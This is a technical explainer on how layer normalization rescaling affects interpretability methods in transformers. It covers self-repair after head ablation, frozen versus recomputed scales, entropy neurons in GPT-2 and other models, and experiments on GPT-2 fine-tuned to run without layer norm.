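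### Why removing a head usually shortens the stream

Write the final stream as $r = h + q$, where $h$ is the head's output and $q$ is everything else, all of it centred. The squared length before the ablation is

$$\lVert r \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + 2\,q \cdot h + \lVert h \rVert^2$$

and after zero ablation it is $\lVert q \rVert^2$. The stream gets shorter unless $h$ points against the rest of the stream strongly enough for $2\,q \cdot h$ to be below $-\lVert h \rVert^2$. Even a head that writes at right angles to everything else makes the stream longer, so removing it makes the stream shorter.

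How much removing $h$ shortens the stream depends mostly on how closely $h$ aligns with the rest of it. If $h$ is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to the rest, removing it shortens the stream by 0.5%. If it points the same way as the rest, removing it shortens the stream by 10%. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components are often correlated in this way. When a head writes strongly towards the correct next token, other components are probably doing the same. Their top-2% filter selects these tokens, so it also favours cases where rescaling is large.

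Resample ablation replaces the head's output $h$ with a different output, $h'$. If the two are equally long, the stream gets shorter only when $h$ was better aligned with the rest of the stream than $h'$ is. Mean ablation replaces $h$ with the head's average output, which is shorter than a typical output because the parts that vary between texts partly cancel. Zero ablation should therefore shorten the stream most reliably, and resample ablation least reliably.

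Rushing and Nanda found that ablating L11H2 (layer 11, head 2) of Pythia-160M lowered the layer normalization scale on 90.66% of the head's top 2% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. These percentages measure how often the scale fell, not by how much, and Rushing and Nanda chose this head because it shows the effect well. Removing a last-layer head can shorten the residual stream by around 5%. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of one last-layer head affected the scale much more than the other two kinds of ablation did, while for another head all three had similar effects.

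### How zero ablation can raise the correct logit

As with the removal of B in the toy model, deleting a head with a positive direct effect $d$ can raise the correct logit $\ell$. By the formula, this happens whenever

$$d < \ell\left(1 - \frac{S'}{S}\right)$$

When layer normalization is recomputed, ablating a head can raise the correct token's logit even if the head had been increasing it. If the logit is 10 and the ablation shortens the residual stream by 5%, this happens for every head with a direct effect below 0.5. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases in Pythia-160M when they zero-ablated a last-layer head that had favoured the correct token.

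The three kinds of ablation also differ in how much of the head's or neuron's signal they remove, and freezing the scale doesn't correct for that. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that carry a model's judgment of whether a statement is true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, removes the information about truth. Setting it to 0 overshoots, giving the model a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does. Mean ablation sets it near the midpoint on average but not for every pair, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another text. So if zero ablation of a component produces more apparent repair than mean ablation, the reason may be a bigger change in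 length, a bigger change in signal, or both.

### The 30% figure

To estimate how much self-repair comes from rescaling, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs, again using the scale from the unmodified run. They subtracted this total from the self-repair and attributed the remainder to the final layer norm. They then divided the remainder on each token by the ablated head's clean direct effect.

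Some of these percentages were extreme because the direct effect can be much smaller than the rescaling, so Rushing and Nanda clipped each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging. Three tokens with values of −50%, 10% and 400% would average 120% without clipping and 37% with it. With clipping and the top-2% filter, the average was around 30% in many layers of most of the models. They describe this figure as directional, meaning it is evidence that rescaling matters but not a precise measure of how much.

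The cap makes the average hard to interpret. Rescaling might account for 30% of the direct effect on every token, or for all of it on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest. Rushing and Nanda say the figure could partly mean that rescaling exceeds the direct effect in 30% of cases. The lower limit also raises the average by turning negative values into zero, so even values scattered evenly around zero would have a positive average after capping.

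The denominator of the 30% figure is also easy to misquote. Rushing and Nanda calculate it as a share of the head's direct effect, but elsewhere in the paper they describe it as up to around 30% of self-repair. If self-repair makes up 60% of a head's direct effect, rescaling worth 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair.

The estimate covers only the final layer norm. Ablating a head in an earlier layer also changes the layer norm scales in later layers, which partly explains why later heads and MLPs write something different. The calculation counts those differences as repair by heads and MLPs, so rescaling across the whole network could account for more of the apparent repair than the final scale does.

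Some of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. When the head is ablated, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. For one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Anti-erasure depends on what the head wrote, so freezing the scale doesn't remove it.

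### Looking for backup heads with the scale frozen

The frozen run of GPT-2 small by Gong and colleagues tests whether a known case of repair needs rescaling at all. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads that become more important once the name movers are gone. It scores each head in two steps:

1. Ablate the head in the otherwise intact model and measure how far the output logits move.
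2. Ablate the three name movers, then ablate the head as well, and measure how far this second ablation moves the logits.

The score is the second effect minus the first. Both effects are squared distances that give more weight to tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. Wang and colleagues had identified eight backup heads for this task, which leaves 133 other heads for comparison. The quality measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head.

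Rescaling could plausibly produce a false signal here, because a head could appear to gain importance while writing exactly what it wrote before.

Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations with every scale frozen, and again with the centring averages frozen too. As a check, they replayed the recorded values without any ablation and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

| Normalization in the ablated runs | AUC for the known backups | Wrongly ordered pairs, out of 1,064 |
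|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | 0.941 | about 63 |
| Scale frozen | 0.983 | about 18 |
| Scale and average frozen | 0.978 | about 23 |

With the scale frozen, the backup heads kept 0.81 of their growth in importance, which fell on average from 0.076 to 0.062. The average for the other heads fell from −0.001 to −0.030. Rescaling had therefore added about 0.014 to the average score of the backup heads and about 0.029 to that of the other heads. Because it had raised the other heads more, the backup heads stood out more clearly with the scale frozen.

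The missing 19% of growth can't be compared with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because the 19% is a share of a squared distance over the whole vocabulary and the 30% is a share of one token's logit. The frozen run also covers every layer norm instead of only the last.

Other measurements on the same task show that the heads' outputs change. Removing the name movers raised the combined direct effect of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to +0.39. Gong and colleagues calculated these values with each run's own final scale, so the values include rescaling at the final layer norm. But that rescaling multiplies every head's direct effect by the same positive factor, so it can't turn a negative total into a positive one. Holding the eight backups at their clean outputs after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

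The freezing experiment covers one task in one small model, with only eight heads to find. It also used zero ablation, which tends to change the stream's length most. With layer norms recomputed as usual, the AUC was already 0.974 under mean ablation and 0.961 under resample ablation, so part of the gain from freezing may come from correcting for the choice of zero ablation. Frozen runs with the other kinds of ablation would settle this, but Gong and colleagues didn't report any.

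### Smaller shares in larger models

Ahmad and colleagues report a much smaller role for rescaling in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They changed the one or two neurons that carry the true/false verdict and measured how the contributions of later neurons and other directions shifted. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the shifts they checked.

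Their intervention makes a low figure likely because it moves a neuron's activation towards its value on the partner prompt instead of deleting a whole head's output. Such a change need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. Rescaling also couldn't have caused some of the shifts. One neuron in Gemma went from opposing the correct verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as they reversed the signal more strongly. The 4.5% and the 30% can both be right, because they come from different edits, components and selections of text.

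Ahmad and colleagues also offer a different account of self-repair in general. Within the normal range of the verdict signal, a later component's contribution changed roughly linearly as they varied the signal. Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On this account, the opposition already exists in the unmodified model, and ablation only reduces it, without triggering any new response.

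### Artefact or part of the model

Rushing and Nanda lean towards treating layer norm's share of the repair as an artefact. They first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but came to see this part as a side effect of how ablation changes the stream's length. Comparing ablation types supports their view, because if the same head on the same tokens appears better repaired under zero ablation than under mean ablation, some of the repair reflects the researcher's choice of replacement. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, freezing layer norm during ablation, or using path patching. Path patching alone doesn't remove rescaling, though, since the original algorithm recomputes the scale.

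*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the scale as a constant in the backward pass for the same reason. Without that step, the method became less accurate at finding the important words in an input for most models. For a small Llama model on yes/no questions, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, though for one Qwen model it mostly rose.

The opposing argument is that the deployed model always recomputes the scale. If an engineer deletes a head to make a model smaller, the remaining logits get larger, and a frozen run would predict the wrong probabilities. Some neurons work mainly by changing the scale. Rescaling is passive, but it can still be real repair, because if Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of the repair by heads and neurons is passive too.

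Rescaling differs from other kinds of repair in that it happens regardless of what the ablated head wrote, whereas a backup name mover supplies the name that the ablated heads would have supplied. A search for components that can take over a head's job should therefore freeze the scale, as the rise in AUC suggests. Predicting how the model will behave without the head requires the recomputed run, preferably with the replacement that matches the planned change, which is zero for a deleted head.

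## Entropy neurons: an effect that disappears when the scale is frozen

In the ablation experiments on attention heads, rescaling made it harder to measure what a head does, but it is the main way a few neurons in the last MLP affect the output. Ablating these neurons changes the model's confidence in an ordinary run but hardly changes the output when the final scale is frozen.

Every MLP neuron has a fixed vector of output weights. On each token, the neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so a neuron that keeps a long output vector presumably lowers the model's loss (the negative log probability it gives the correct token) enough to offset the penalty. It was therefore puzzling that some neurons had very long output vectors but hardly any visible effect on the logits.

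Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found such neurons in GPT-2 medium. In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, yet the logit lens mapped those vectors to a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons add something like a constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this with interventions.

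In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) intervened on a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium that had the 15th longest weight vector in the model and the most uniform effect on the logits of any neuron. When they fixed its activation at larger and larger values, the final scale rose steeply and the rank of the correct token barely moved. The entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens, went up. They compared this neuron with 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. They named the type "entropy neurons" and also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy.

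They noted that forcing an activation to a high value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text, and that a higher activation sometimes lowered the entropy instead.

### From a longer stream to a flatter distribution

Suppose that without the neuron, the final stream has length 10 and the model gives three candidate tokens logits of 5, 3 and 1.

1. It adds a vector of length 7.5, in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero and that lies at right angles to the rest of the stream.
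2. The stream grows from length 10 to 12.5.
3. The final layer norm divides by a number 1.25 times as large.
4. All three logits shrink to 80% of their size, to 4, 2.4 and 0.8.
5. The gaps between the logits shrink too, so the softmax gives a flatter distribution. The top token falls from 87% to 80% but stays on top.

The table gives the loss for each token that might turn out to be correct.

| Correct token | Loss with the neuron | Loss without it, scale recomputed | Loss without it, scale frozen |
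|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Second | 1.82 | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Third | 3.42 | 4.14 | 3.42 |

The neuron raises the loss by 0.07 when the model's top-ranked token is correct and lowers it by 0.73 when the third-ranked token is correct. In the frozen column it has no effect, because it contributes only to the denominator, which is held fixed.

Step 2 depends on the rest of the stream. If the rest already points against the neuron's output vector, a moderate activation reduces the stream's norm and sharpens the distribution. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall, which they left unexplained.

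### One ablation, two denominators

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism on ordinary text in GPT-2 small. They chose six last-layer neurons with long output vectors and a nearly uniform effect on the logits. To measure uniformity, they computed the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token's row of the unembedding matrix, then took the variance over the vocabulary. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

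They used mean ablation, so the activation $n_i$ of neuron $i$ becomes its average $\bar n_i$. If $x$ is the final stream and $w_i$ the neuron's output vector, the ablated stream is

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i$$

The total effect (TE) is the average absolute change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ when the final layer norm runs as usual:

$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{-i})\big)\Big|$$

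The direct effect (DE) comes from the same ablation, but the denominator keeps its value from the clean run:

$$\mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,\mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(W_U\left[\frac{x^{-i} - m(x^{-i})}{S(x)}\odot\gamma + \beta\right]\right)\right|$$

The two ablated runs differ only in the scale, which is $S(x^{-i})$ in one and $S(x)$ in the other. Comparing them is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the final scale, by holding that variable fixed. The method suits the last layer well because no later head or MLP can respond to the ablation, so the neuron can affect the output only through the numerator and denominator of the normalization.

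Stolfo and colleagues ran both versions on 25,600 tokens of C4, a corpus of web text, and compared the six entropy neurons with 100 random ones. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but the gap was large for the entropy neurons. For some of these, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The absolute values in the formulas matter because increases and decreases in loss can cancel in a signed average. In the toy example, suppose the first token is correct nine times out of ten and the third token once. Ablating the neuron then lowers the loss by 0.07 nine times and raises it by 0.73 once. The signed average is a rise of only 0.006, even though the neuron changes every prediction, whereas the average absolute change is 0.14.

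### The fraction that passes through the scale

Stolfo and colleagues scored every neuron in the last layer by $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$. A value near 1 means that the effect disappears when the scale is frozen, and a value near 0 means that freezing makes no difference. They preferred this ratio to the raw size of the effect through the scale because a neuron that strongly boosts one token also increases the norm of the residual stream. Such a neuron would score high on the raw measure despite having a large direct effect.

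The ratio isn't a true share, because the absolute effects through the two routes need not add up to the total. It can be negative when the routes oppose each other. In the earlier two-coordinate toy model, the same ratio on logits is 1 − 0.40/0.245, or −0.63, for component A. For component B it is 1 − 0.10/0.190, or 0.47, even though B's frozen and recomputed effects have opposite signs. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the frozen effect is a fifth the size of the recomputed one, in either the same or the opposite direction.

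### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small maps the 768 coordinates of the residual stream to 50,257 logits. It is odd for a vector with a large norm to have almost no effect on the logits, because with so many more outputs than inputs, one would expect every direction in the residual stream to change at least one logit.

Singular value decomposition shows how this can happen. It splits the unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies that direction. In GPT-2 small, the sorted singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, so the matrix maps a vector in the last dozen directions to nearly zero logits. Stolfo and colleagues call the space these directions span the effective null space of the unembedding, "effective" because the values are tiny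 but not exactly zero.

For each neuron they then calculated $\rho$, the length of the part of its output vector that lies in this space, divided by the vector's full length. A vector pointing in a random direction would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125, since the space covers 12 of 768 dimensions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest fraction of their effect passing through the scale. This agreement supports the argument because $\rho$ comes from the weights alone, while the fraction comes from running the model on text.

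It is less clear why training would leave a dozen directions nearly unused. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which randomly zeroes coordinates during training and so encourages redundant encoding. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. This supports a link between dropout and the null space but doesn't show whether dropout also produces more entropy neurons. They also cite work by Cancedda that ties the same directions to attention sinks, the tendency of many heads to attend mostly to the first token. If that connection holds, entropy neurons may be using a space that exists for other reasons.

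### Other models

The same analysis found high-$\rho$ neurons that act through the scale in GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 7B uses RMSNorm, which doesn't affect the procedure. On 4,000 tokens, ablating its entropy neurons changed the output entropy considerably but rarely changed the predicted token.

The final layer normalization scale accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma, where freezing the scale would therefore leave more than half of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture and training settings but tested neither. They also used smaller samples for the larger models, with 30 sequences of 256 tokens for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma, compared with 100 for GPT-2 small.

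### Lower confidence on repeated text

Flattening the distribution raises the loss on right answers and lowers it on confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern for neuron 11.2378 (layer 11, index 2378), one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. In one C4 text, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation there kept the loss from spiking. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern. But the toy table shows that anything that flattens the distribution would do this, so the pattern alone isn't evidence that the neuron regulates confidence. Testing that requires looking at when the neuron activates.

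Stolfo and colleagues tested the six neurons on repeated text, where induction heads let the model predict the second copy with high confidence. They took 100 tokens from C4 and repeated them. Four of the neurons changed their activation substantially in the second half. They then capped each neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first half. Capping 11.2378 cut the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. The effects of the others were smaller, and for two of them capping raised the entropy slightly.

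The 70% is relative to an entropy that the repetition had already lowered, and long exact repeats are unusual in real text. On natural C4 passages that repeat a six-token sequence, capping the same neuron lowered entropy by up to 20%.

Another neuron, 11.2870, is most active on the first few tokens of a repeat. Caution makes sense there because, for example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may well introduce someone else.

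The induction heads appear to cause this. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the strongest one, L5H1, to attend only to the first token, where heads often attend when inactive, neuron 11.2378's average activation during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation stayed at about 8. That average contains information that a repeat is under way but not which token comes next, so most of the neuron's response seems to depend on whether a repeat is under way. For five of the six neurons, the signal doesn't come directly from the induction heads, and later attention heads and MLPs probably relay it.

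None of the induction experiments included a run with the scale frozen, so the evidence that the change in entropy comes through the scale is indirect. It is an inference from the earlier measurements on general text, though a strong one for a neuron that writes almost entirely into the null space.

### What a frozen analysis would miss

Direct logit attribution would assign these neurons almost no effect, and so would ablation with frozen scales. A researcher who used one method to check the other would wrongly conclude that the neurons don't matter, because both methods miss effects that act through the layer normalization scale.

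The case against freezing is stronger for entropy neurons than for ablated heads, where the rescaling depended partly on the researcher's choice of replacement. Mean ablation of an entropy neuron removes only the neuron's ordinary variation around its average. If removing that variation changes the final scale, the variation was already affecting the scale in the unmodified model.

Running only the recomputed version would be just as wrong, because a large total effect could come from an entropy neuron or from a neuron that promotes particular words. Distinguishing them requires comparing the recomputed and frozen runs.

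The design also works for other intermediate variables. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that some neurons regulate confidence by moving the output towards or away from the token frequency distribution. They ablated neurons in Pythia-410M, restored the part of the logits that lies along the direction of log token frequency, and counted the remaining change as the direct effect. Several neurons, which they called token frequency neurons, lost much of their effect this way. Unlike entropy neurons, these change the logits directly, so freezing the final scale wouldn't hide their effect.

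### Later work

Baroni and colleagues found that ablating entropy neurons has no effect in a version of GPT-2 medium retrained to run without layer norm, as the mechanism predicts.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, dispute one of the selection criteria. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons with a uniform logit effect and a high $\rho$ have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so they dropped the requirement of a long one. This weakens the original argument, which started from the idea that weights this large must be useful. A neuron with a short output vector can lengthen the residual stream much only if its activation is large. The Llama-3-8B neurons have the weights expected of entropy neurons, but the study did not compare frozen and recomputed runs, so it does not show that they work through the scale.

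Which directions count as part of the null space is also partly a matter of choice. For GPT-2 small, Tighidet and colleagues counted 40, while Stolfo and colleagues had used 12.

Their main claim is that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt, from the model's own knowledge or from neither. Mean ablation of the neurons changed the source of the answer in 1.0% of prompts for Phi-1.5, 0.5% for Llama-3-8B and 0.1% for Pythia-1.4B. These effects are small, but for the first two models they exceeded those of nearly all of 100 random sets of neurons. The clearest shift was among answers from neither source. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of these became copies of the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Only 0.5% of answers from the model's own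 knowledge became copies, compared with 0.9% for random neurons.

Rescaling can't explain the switches in Llama-3-8B, because the models always output the highest-scoring token and, with no learned bias in the final norm, rescaling doesn't change which token that is. The switches must come from the small part of the neurons' output that does reach the logits, so they would all still occur with the final scale frozen. Tighidet and colleagues therefore measured a different effect from the one that gave the neurons their name. This effect can become very large at unusual activations. Setting the Llama-3-8B neurons three standard deviations above their mean changed the source of 99.5% of answers.

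Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, question whether confidence is regulated only in the last layer. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, they found that several open models have a phase in their upper layers where confidence is corrected, and they present this as complementary to the account based on entropy neurons. A neuron in one of those earlier layers could also act through the scale, but the two-run test is harder to interpret there because the neuron's output passes through several layer norms, and freezing the scales also changes what the later heads and MLPs compute.

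## GPT-2 with its layer norms removed: a test of the frozen approximation

Freezing the layer norm scale only approximates what GPT-2 does after an edit, because the model recomputes the scale. A researcher can make the approximation exact by changing the model. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced every layer norm scale in GPT-2 small with a constant and briefly trained the model to adapt. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters.

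Replacing the divisor with a constant changes the model more than freezing the normalization does, because it divides every token's stream by the same number and so alters the unedited run too. If the toy layer norm always divided by 10, the stream (8, 6) would still give token T a logit of 0.80. The stream (4, 3) would give it 0.40, although a real layer norm produces the same output for both streams.

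The adapted model has no normalization scales left to recompute, so frozen and recomputed normalization give the same result at every layer after an edit to the residual stream.

### Removing the scales one at a time

The idea seemed feasible because the scale in GPT-2 doesn't vary much between tokens, except for the first token of a text and the marker that separates texts. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's stream grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Dividing it by an average scale leaves a vector several times too long.

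When Heimersheim replaced all the scales with constants at once, the loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, and training couldn't repair it. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. He therefore replaced the scales in stages, fine-tuning the model on web text between them. He gave the first token and the end-of-text marker a separate, larger constant, which he removed at the end. He also split the layer norm before each attention layer in two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because a constant scale disrupted the values more.

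The later schedule for GPT-2 small takes 300 training steps of about half a million tokens each:

1. The model trains for 20 steps with every layer norm in place.
2. From step 20, the 12 layer norms before the MLPs lose their scales, one every two steps.
3. From step 44, the same happens to the layer norms for queries and keys.
4. From step 68, the layer norms for values follow, one every three steps.
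5. The final layer norm goes at step 104, and the model keeps training until step 300.

Each removal usually makes the loss jump, and the following training steps bring it down again. The average scale also drifts as the weights change, so a constant computed before training would be out of date by the time of removal. Baroni and colleagues therefore recompute the average on every batch and fix it only when they remove the layer norm. For the two largest models, they use a running average, which blends each new batch into the earlier ones.

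They also add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(S - \hat S)^2\big]$$

Here $S$ is the scale of one token at the final layer norm, and $\hat S$ is the average over the batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0.1 for the small model to 0.01 for XL. The penalty trains the model to give all tokens residual streams of similar length, so that one constant fits them. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models. Even with the penalty, training sometimes failed, most often while removing the value scales.

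### The cost in loss

Fine-tuning alone changes a model, so Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a control of each size for the same number of steps, keeping its layer norms intact. They measured the loss on The Pile after removing texts that contained characters absent from the fine-tuning data.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned control | Norm-free | Norm-free minus original | Norm-free minus control |
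|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | +0.086 | +0.065 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | +0.096 | +0.063 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | +0.081 | +0.009 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | +0.025 | +0.017 |

The +0.03 for GPT-2 XL is the rounded gap in loss from the original model. For scale, Heimersheim estimated that a GPT-2 small with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million would have a loss roughly 0.05 higher. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap to the control.

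On the unfiltered Pile, norm-free GPT-2 XL has a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians are close (1.09 and 1.01). Three texts out of 10,000 cause the gap in means. They contain characters, such as tabs, that were absent from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some later tokens exceeds a million. A real final layer norm limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, and therefore the size of the logits, but dividing by a constant does not. Frozen normalization has the same weakness when a researcher's edit makes the residual stream vector very long.

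### How far direct logit attribution is from the direct effect

Baroni and colleagues measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 small directly affects the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They computed this in two ways: direct logit attribution, which uses the stored final layer norm scale, and the direct effect, which recomputes the scale. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two, as a percentage of the average absolute direct effect.

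In the toy model, the attributions for A, B and the remainder are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30, and the direct effects are 0.245, −0.190 and 0.093. The absolute differences add up to 0.652 and the absolute direct effects to 0.528, so the error is 0.652/0.528, or 123%.

| GPT-2 small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Fine-tuned control | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Norm-free | 0% | 0% to 0% |

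The zero is mathematically guaranteed, because both methods are the same calculation once the divisor is constant, so it mostly confirms that the code is right. The 49% is more useful because it shows how much the choice of scale matters in a model that many circuit studies have used.

The experiment removes the head by subtracting its whole output, which is zero ablation. The gap would probably be smaller with mean or resample ablation. Part of the gap may also be a shift common to all logits, which the softmax cancels, because the comparison used one token's logit instead of the difference between two tokens' logits.

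### Attribution patching does not improve

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation that a researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $f$ is the output measure, $a$ an activation and $a'$ its replacement, the estimate is

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a' - a)$$

The method extrapolates linearly from the slope at the current activation, so it is exact only if the rest of the model is linear.

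Layer norm turns this line into a curve. In the toy model, the slope of T's logit at (8, 6) is (0.036, −0.048). Removing A changes the stream by (−4, 0), so the estimated effect is −0.144, while the recomputed effect is −0.245. When a patch points along the stream, the slope in that direction is zero, so the estimate is zero however large the patch is. Neel Nanda called layer norm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason, and removing it should have improved the estimates.

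Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect object prompts. They patched the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching does especially badly, and compared its estimates with the results of activation patching. The estimates were no more accurate for the norm-free model than for the fine-tuned control. The norm-free model's error was larger by 0.026 on average, in units of normalized logit difference summed over positions, which is small compared with the variation between layers (a standard deviation of 0.082).

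The two results are consistent because the methods cover different parts of the model. Only the final layer norm lies between a head's direct contribution and the logits. A patch to the residual stream before block 3 passes through nine blocks, and the attention softmax and MLP in each remain nonlinear after the layer norm scales are removed.

The softmax alone can make an estimate badly wrong. *AtP* (2024) traces some of attribution patching's misses to heads whose attention is saturated. Suppose a head gives two source tokens scores of 10 and 0. Nearly all its attention goes to the first token, and the gradient is close to zero. If a patch lowers the first score by 12, the estimated fall in that token's attention is 0.0005, but the real fall is 0.88. *AtP* corrects this by calculating the softmax exactly for a changed query or key and using the gradient only for what comes after.

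*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes the error to the whole path from the patch to the output. It splits the error into a large term that grows with the square of the patch's size and a smaller cubic remainder, and it estimates the large term with one extra calculation on the gradient. On this account, several kinds of curvature contribute at once, so removing one may not reduce the error much.

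The experiment rules out layer norm as the main obstacle for this kind of patch, but it doesn't show that layer norm adds no error in the original model. Errors from different sources can partly cancel, and fine-tuning may have made the remaining nonlinear parts more sharply curved. Replacing the whole residual stream at a position is also a large edit, and layer norm could cause a much larger share of the error when only a single late head is patched.

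### Confidence neurons in the norm-free model

Entropy neurons, which Baroni and colleagues call confidence neurons, act by changing the final layer norm's scale, so they should lose that effect when the scale is constant. In GPT-2 medium, the test used last-layer neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144, which had the highest ratio of output vector length to unevenness of logit effect in the original, the control and the norm-free version.

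Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated the three neurons together on the filtered Pile. In the original model, the output entropy fell by more than 3% while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The control showed the same pattern with smaller changes, so fine-tuning had weakened the neurons even without the removal of a scale. In the norm-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

The norm-free model is also overconfident. Its average entropy is 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, is 0.034, compared with about 0.019 for the original. (The paper prints 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The disabled neurons are too weak to explain most of the difference in entropy. Ablating them in the original lowers entropy by roughly 0.09, about a quarter of the 0.33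 difference.

A comparison in GPT-2 small supports the same conclusion. Ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same as the norm-free model's, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. Without ablation, the gap in the loss table is 0.065, so switching off the neurons seems to explain almost none of it. With the neurons ablated, the two models are equally confident on average, and the norm-free one predicts worse for some other reason.

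Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, suggest one source of the overconfidence. With a real final layer norm, training can't lower the loss by making the final residual stream longer, because the division cancels the extra length. Without the norm, a longer stream produces larger logits, which lower the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. In small models trained on children's stories, the logits grew quickly once the final norm was removed, and a penalty that held the scale near a fixed target largely stopped this. Baroni and colleagues' penalty uses the current batch average as its target, so it evens out the scales across tokens but doesn't stop them all from growing together.

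### What low loss leaves open

Heimersheim took the small loss in GPT-2 small as evidence that freezing the scale, as circuit studies do, probably doesn't hide important behaviour. He added that the model without fine-tuning "absolutely does not work" with constant scales. His result shows that a nearly equivalent model can do without the scales, not that the original makes little use of them. The confidence neurons are a counterexample because the original uses them through the scale and a frozen analysis misses them, yet ablating them barely changes the average loss. A behaviour can therefore disappear with little change in average loss, which is the measure the removal experiments rely on.

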